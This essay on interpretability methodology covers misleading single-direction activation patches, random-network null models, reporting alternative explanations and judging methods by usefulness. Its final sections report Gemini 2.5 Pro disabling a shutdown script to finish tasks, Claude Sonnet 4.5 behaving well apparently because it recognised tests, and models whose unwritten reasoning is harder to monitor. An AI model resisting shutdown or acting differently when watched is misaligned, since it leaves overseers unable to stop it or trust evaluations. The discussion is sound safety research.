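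The score is informative only if researchers restrict the map, because with an unrestricted map they can find variables that the network doesn't have. But the restriction assumes something about how networks store variables. For example, if researchers allow only linear maps, they may miss a variable that the network stores non-linearly.

### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Even a single linear direction can mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied patching along one direction, the simplest form of the swap that DAS uses. Suppose the base prompt is "The Colosseum is in" and the source prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in". For a single direction v of length 1, the DAS formula reduces to

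h(new) = h(base) + (v · h(source) − v · h(base)) v

If the model now answers "Paris", it is natural to conclude that v stores the location. For the patch to work, the two prompts must differ along v, and later parts of the model must respond to a change along v. Makelov and colleagues showed that these two properties can come from unrelated directions:

v = (q + r) / √2

Here q and r have length 1 and are at right angles. The direction q is disconnected, meaning that it differs between the prompts but no later part of the model reads it. The direction r is dormant, meaning that it could change the answer but has the same value on both prompts. If the source exceeds the base by D along q, the two activations differ by D/√2 along v. Substituting this into the first formula gives

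h(new) = h(base) + (D/2)(q + r)

The change along q doesn't affect the model's answer, but the change of D/2 along r does. The patch has therefore turned a difference that the model never uses into a change that affects its answer.

For example, suppose an activation has two entries, the first disconnected and the second dormant. The source is (4, 0) and the base is (−4, 0), so D is 8 and the patched activation is (0, 4). Later layers read only the second entry, which is 0 on both prompts but 4 after the patch. The patch changes the output, even though the model wasn't using this component to distinguish the prompts.

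A researcher who tested only v would see a successful patch, but two further tests expose the mistake. Swapping the whole activation gives (4, 0), so the second entry stays at 0 and the output doesn't change. Removing the ignored part of v leaves only the second entry, and patching along that direction does nothing because the prompts have the same value there.

MLPs are especially prone to this because they have many more hidden units than outputs. In GPT-2 small, each MLP has 3,072 hidden units but adds a vector of 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activations have no effect. Makelov and colleagues used DAS on the indirect object task and found a direction in an MLP that seemed to encode the positions of the names. According to Wang and colleagues' analysis, that MLP contributes almost nothing to the circuit. Makelov and colleagues also found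 a direction that did carry this information and confirmed its role with further experiments. They argue that directions in the residual stream are less prone to the illusion.

The same mechanism may explain why researchers can change a fact in a language model with a small edit to one layer's weights, even when the fact doesn't seem to be stored in that layer. Makelov and colleagues showed that patching along one direction is roughly equivalent to such an edit. A successful edit could therefore work by activating a dormant direction, in which case it isn't evidence that the layer stored the fact.

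### Is it really an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues discuss another interpretation of the same arithmetic, in which the component stores the information twice, in two directions whose effects normally cancel, and the patch changes only one of them. In the example, the source activation (4, 0) is the sum of (2, 2) and (2, −2). Each part carries the difference between the prompts, and their effects on the second entry cancel. Makelov and colleagues find this interpretation implausible as a general account, because nearly every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair of directions.

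Wu and colleagues, some of whom had developed DAS, argued in a 2024 reply that the definition of an illusion is too broad because it also covers explanations that are intuitively right. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions.

The objection to the definition has some force, because a good direction can also have an ignored part. Training rewards any difference between the prompts that makes a swap work better, so DAS may add a disconnected direction to one that the model uses. Measuring how much of the effect remains after removing the ignored part is therefore more informative than checking whether it exists. In any case, a successful patch shows that a direction can control the answer, but the additional tests are needed to show that the model normally uses that direction.

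### Testing against random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes comparing a result with what the same method finds in K networks that lack the mechanism, such as copies with random weights. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random scores at least as high) / (K + 1)

Suppose a probe reads sentiment from a trained model with 78% accuracy. The researcher randomises the model 99 times and trains a new probe on each version. If two of these probes reach at least 78%, then p = (1 + 2) / 100 = 0.03. If 11 do, p is 0.12, and the original probe's accuracy is weak evidence that training mattered, even though it is far above 50%. The formula adds 1 to the count, so p can never be zero, and with 20 random networks its lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

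The paper applied this test with 100 random versions of each model. Sentiment probes did far better than guessing on every layer of a trained BERT, but their accuracy was not significantly higher than on the random versions at any layer. Part-of-speech probes passed the test only on the middle layers. The other layers may still contain information about parts of speech, because much of it is already in the input word vectors and survives random layers.

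A third experiment tested whether probes could predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia-160M. The random versions kept the trained word vectors and randomised everything after them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, which fell to about 38% after the random layers. The trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. By the final layers, the gap was about 25 times the standard deviation of the random scores. Because those scores varied very little, this is strong evidence that the trained layers did better, but not that they did much better.

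A significant result shows that the score is higher than random weights usually produce, but the explanation can still be wrong. In the network with two pathways, the circuit with only A would score higher than most random networks even though it leaves out B. A probe that has learned the style of harmful prompts could also pass if training made style easier to read.

Some false positives will also get through, because a threshold of 0.05 accepts up to 5% of results from systems with no mechanism. The paper therefore goes too far in claiming that no dead-salmon results can remain when the comparison uses fully randomised networks. Researchers who test many layers or components still need to correct for the number of tests.

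### Choosing the right null model

A null model is a system known to lack the mechanism in question, and networks with random weights are only one kind. Others suit different questions:

- Randomising one block tests whether the result depends on what that block learned.
- Using a partly trained version of the model tests whether the result depends on later training.
- Shuffling the labels tests whether the method can produce a good score from meaningless labels.
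- Rotating the activations at random keeps the distances between them but mixes up the individual neurons. It can test whether particular neurons are special.

The null model has to remove the property the claim is about. A random rotation is useless for testing an ordinary linear probe, because its weights can be rotated to match, giving exactly the same score. Similarly, Yona and Greenfeld objected to the randomisation tests of attribution because trained and random networks can have the same correct attribution map. For claims about circuits, random circuits of the same size may be a better comparison, as in Shi and colleagues' tests.

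Some controls take little compute, even for large models. Shuffling labels or rotating activations requires no retraining, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that several such controls need at most one extra run of the model. Randomising a network and repeating a full circuit search takes much more compute, since the search may already require a lot.

### Reporting what the evidence leaves open

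Interpretability papers often report a single circuit or score. Repeating the analysis on resampled prompts would show how much the result depends on the sample. If one edge appears in 97 of 100 repeated searches and another in 52, readers should trust the first more.

But a stable result can be wrong. In the network with two pathways, a search like ACDC might always test A first. Removing A doesn't change the output because B is still there, so the search discards A and then has to keep B. It will return B alone in all 100 repeats, with no sign that A does the same job.

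The paper therefore recommends reporting every explanation that fits, ideally with probabilities. Suppose a researcher starts by giving equal probability to A alone, B alone and both together. Ordinary inputs leave each at 1/3, however many the researcher tries. Forcing A to 1 when X is 0 rules out B alone and raises the other two to 1/2. Forcing B to 1 then rules out A alone. The researcher can use the probabilities to see which experiment is worth doing.

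In real models, the list of explanations depends on choices researchers make beforehand. According to the paper, researchers should state which questions an explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured errors. They can still make choices that favour the explanation they prefer, but readers can then see those choices, such as a search that covered only a few algorithms. The paper exempts exploratory work, where the aim is to come up with hypotheses rather than test them.

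Held-out conditions are most useful when the remaining explanations predict different results for them. Explanations often predict the same results for more prompts from the same templates. MIB's random pairs of sums could distinguish between explanations because they separated the carry from the tens digit. Like the controls for probes, though, such a test can rule out only alternatives someone has thought of.

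### Judging methods by their usefulness

Some researchers would avoid part of this problem by asking less of explanations. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argued for judging methods by whether they help solve real problems. The team recommends proxy tasks, which are measurable problems in current models that stand in for a longer-term goal. For example, finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model can stand in for finding dangerous goals in future systems. The team also recommends trying simple methods first, including reading the model's written reasoning.

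The team bases part of its argument on its own work with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which took up much of 2024. Some of that work reduced the error in reconstructing activations, but nobody could say what a smaller error meant for understanding a model. The team says it learned far more by testing SAEs on tasks, as in its experiments using probes to detect harmful prompts.

In another case, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of mathematics problems. Its written reasoning suggested that it was confused about whether finishing the problems or allowing the shutdown mattered more. If so, clarifying the priority should stop the behavior. When the researchers added to the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They were able to test their explanation this way without finding a circuit.

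Google DeepMind also points to Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model showed no misaligned behaviour on the existing tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for this recognition, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. Anthropic computed the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better.

This result was useful despite a very incomplete understanding of the model, but it didn't avoid non-identifiability. Several other steering vectors also stopped the model from mentioning that it was being tested, yet didn't lead it to attempt blackmail. A researcher who had tried only one of those could have concluded that the model was safe. A researcher could also wrongly conclude that a model is unsafe, because steering can cause bad behaviour as a side effect. Google DeepMind acknowledges that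 ruling this out is a core difficulty.

Models are doing more of their reasoning without writing it out, which complicates this approach. Lindsey gave this trend in December 2026 as one of the reasons for Anthropic's own move towards practical safety work. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Unwritten reasoning makes tools that read activations more valuable, but it also removes one of the main ways to check them.

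The main objection to judging methods by usefulness is that a tool can work on the proxy task and fail unnoticed elsewhere. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that responds only when a model explicitly thinks about lying. It could score perfectly on a benchmark made of such cases yet miss strategic deception. The team's answer is to keep looking for ways the proxy could differ from the real goal, test on different data and replace the proxy task if necessary.

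Usefulness tests also need null models, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues. An agent that finds a hidden goal with an interpretability tool might have found it without the tool, or with a tool that gave it random suggestions to follow up. Comparing all three conditions would show whether the tool's readings helped, but not whether the tool works on other kinds of behaviour. A lie detector matters most for lies that nobody has noticed, which developers can't include in a labelled test set.
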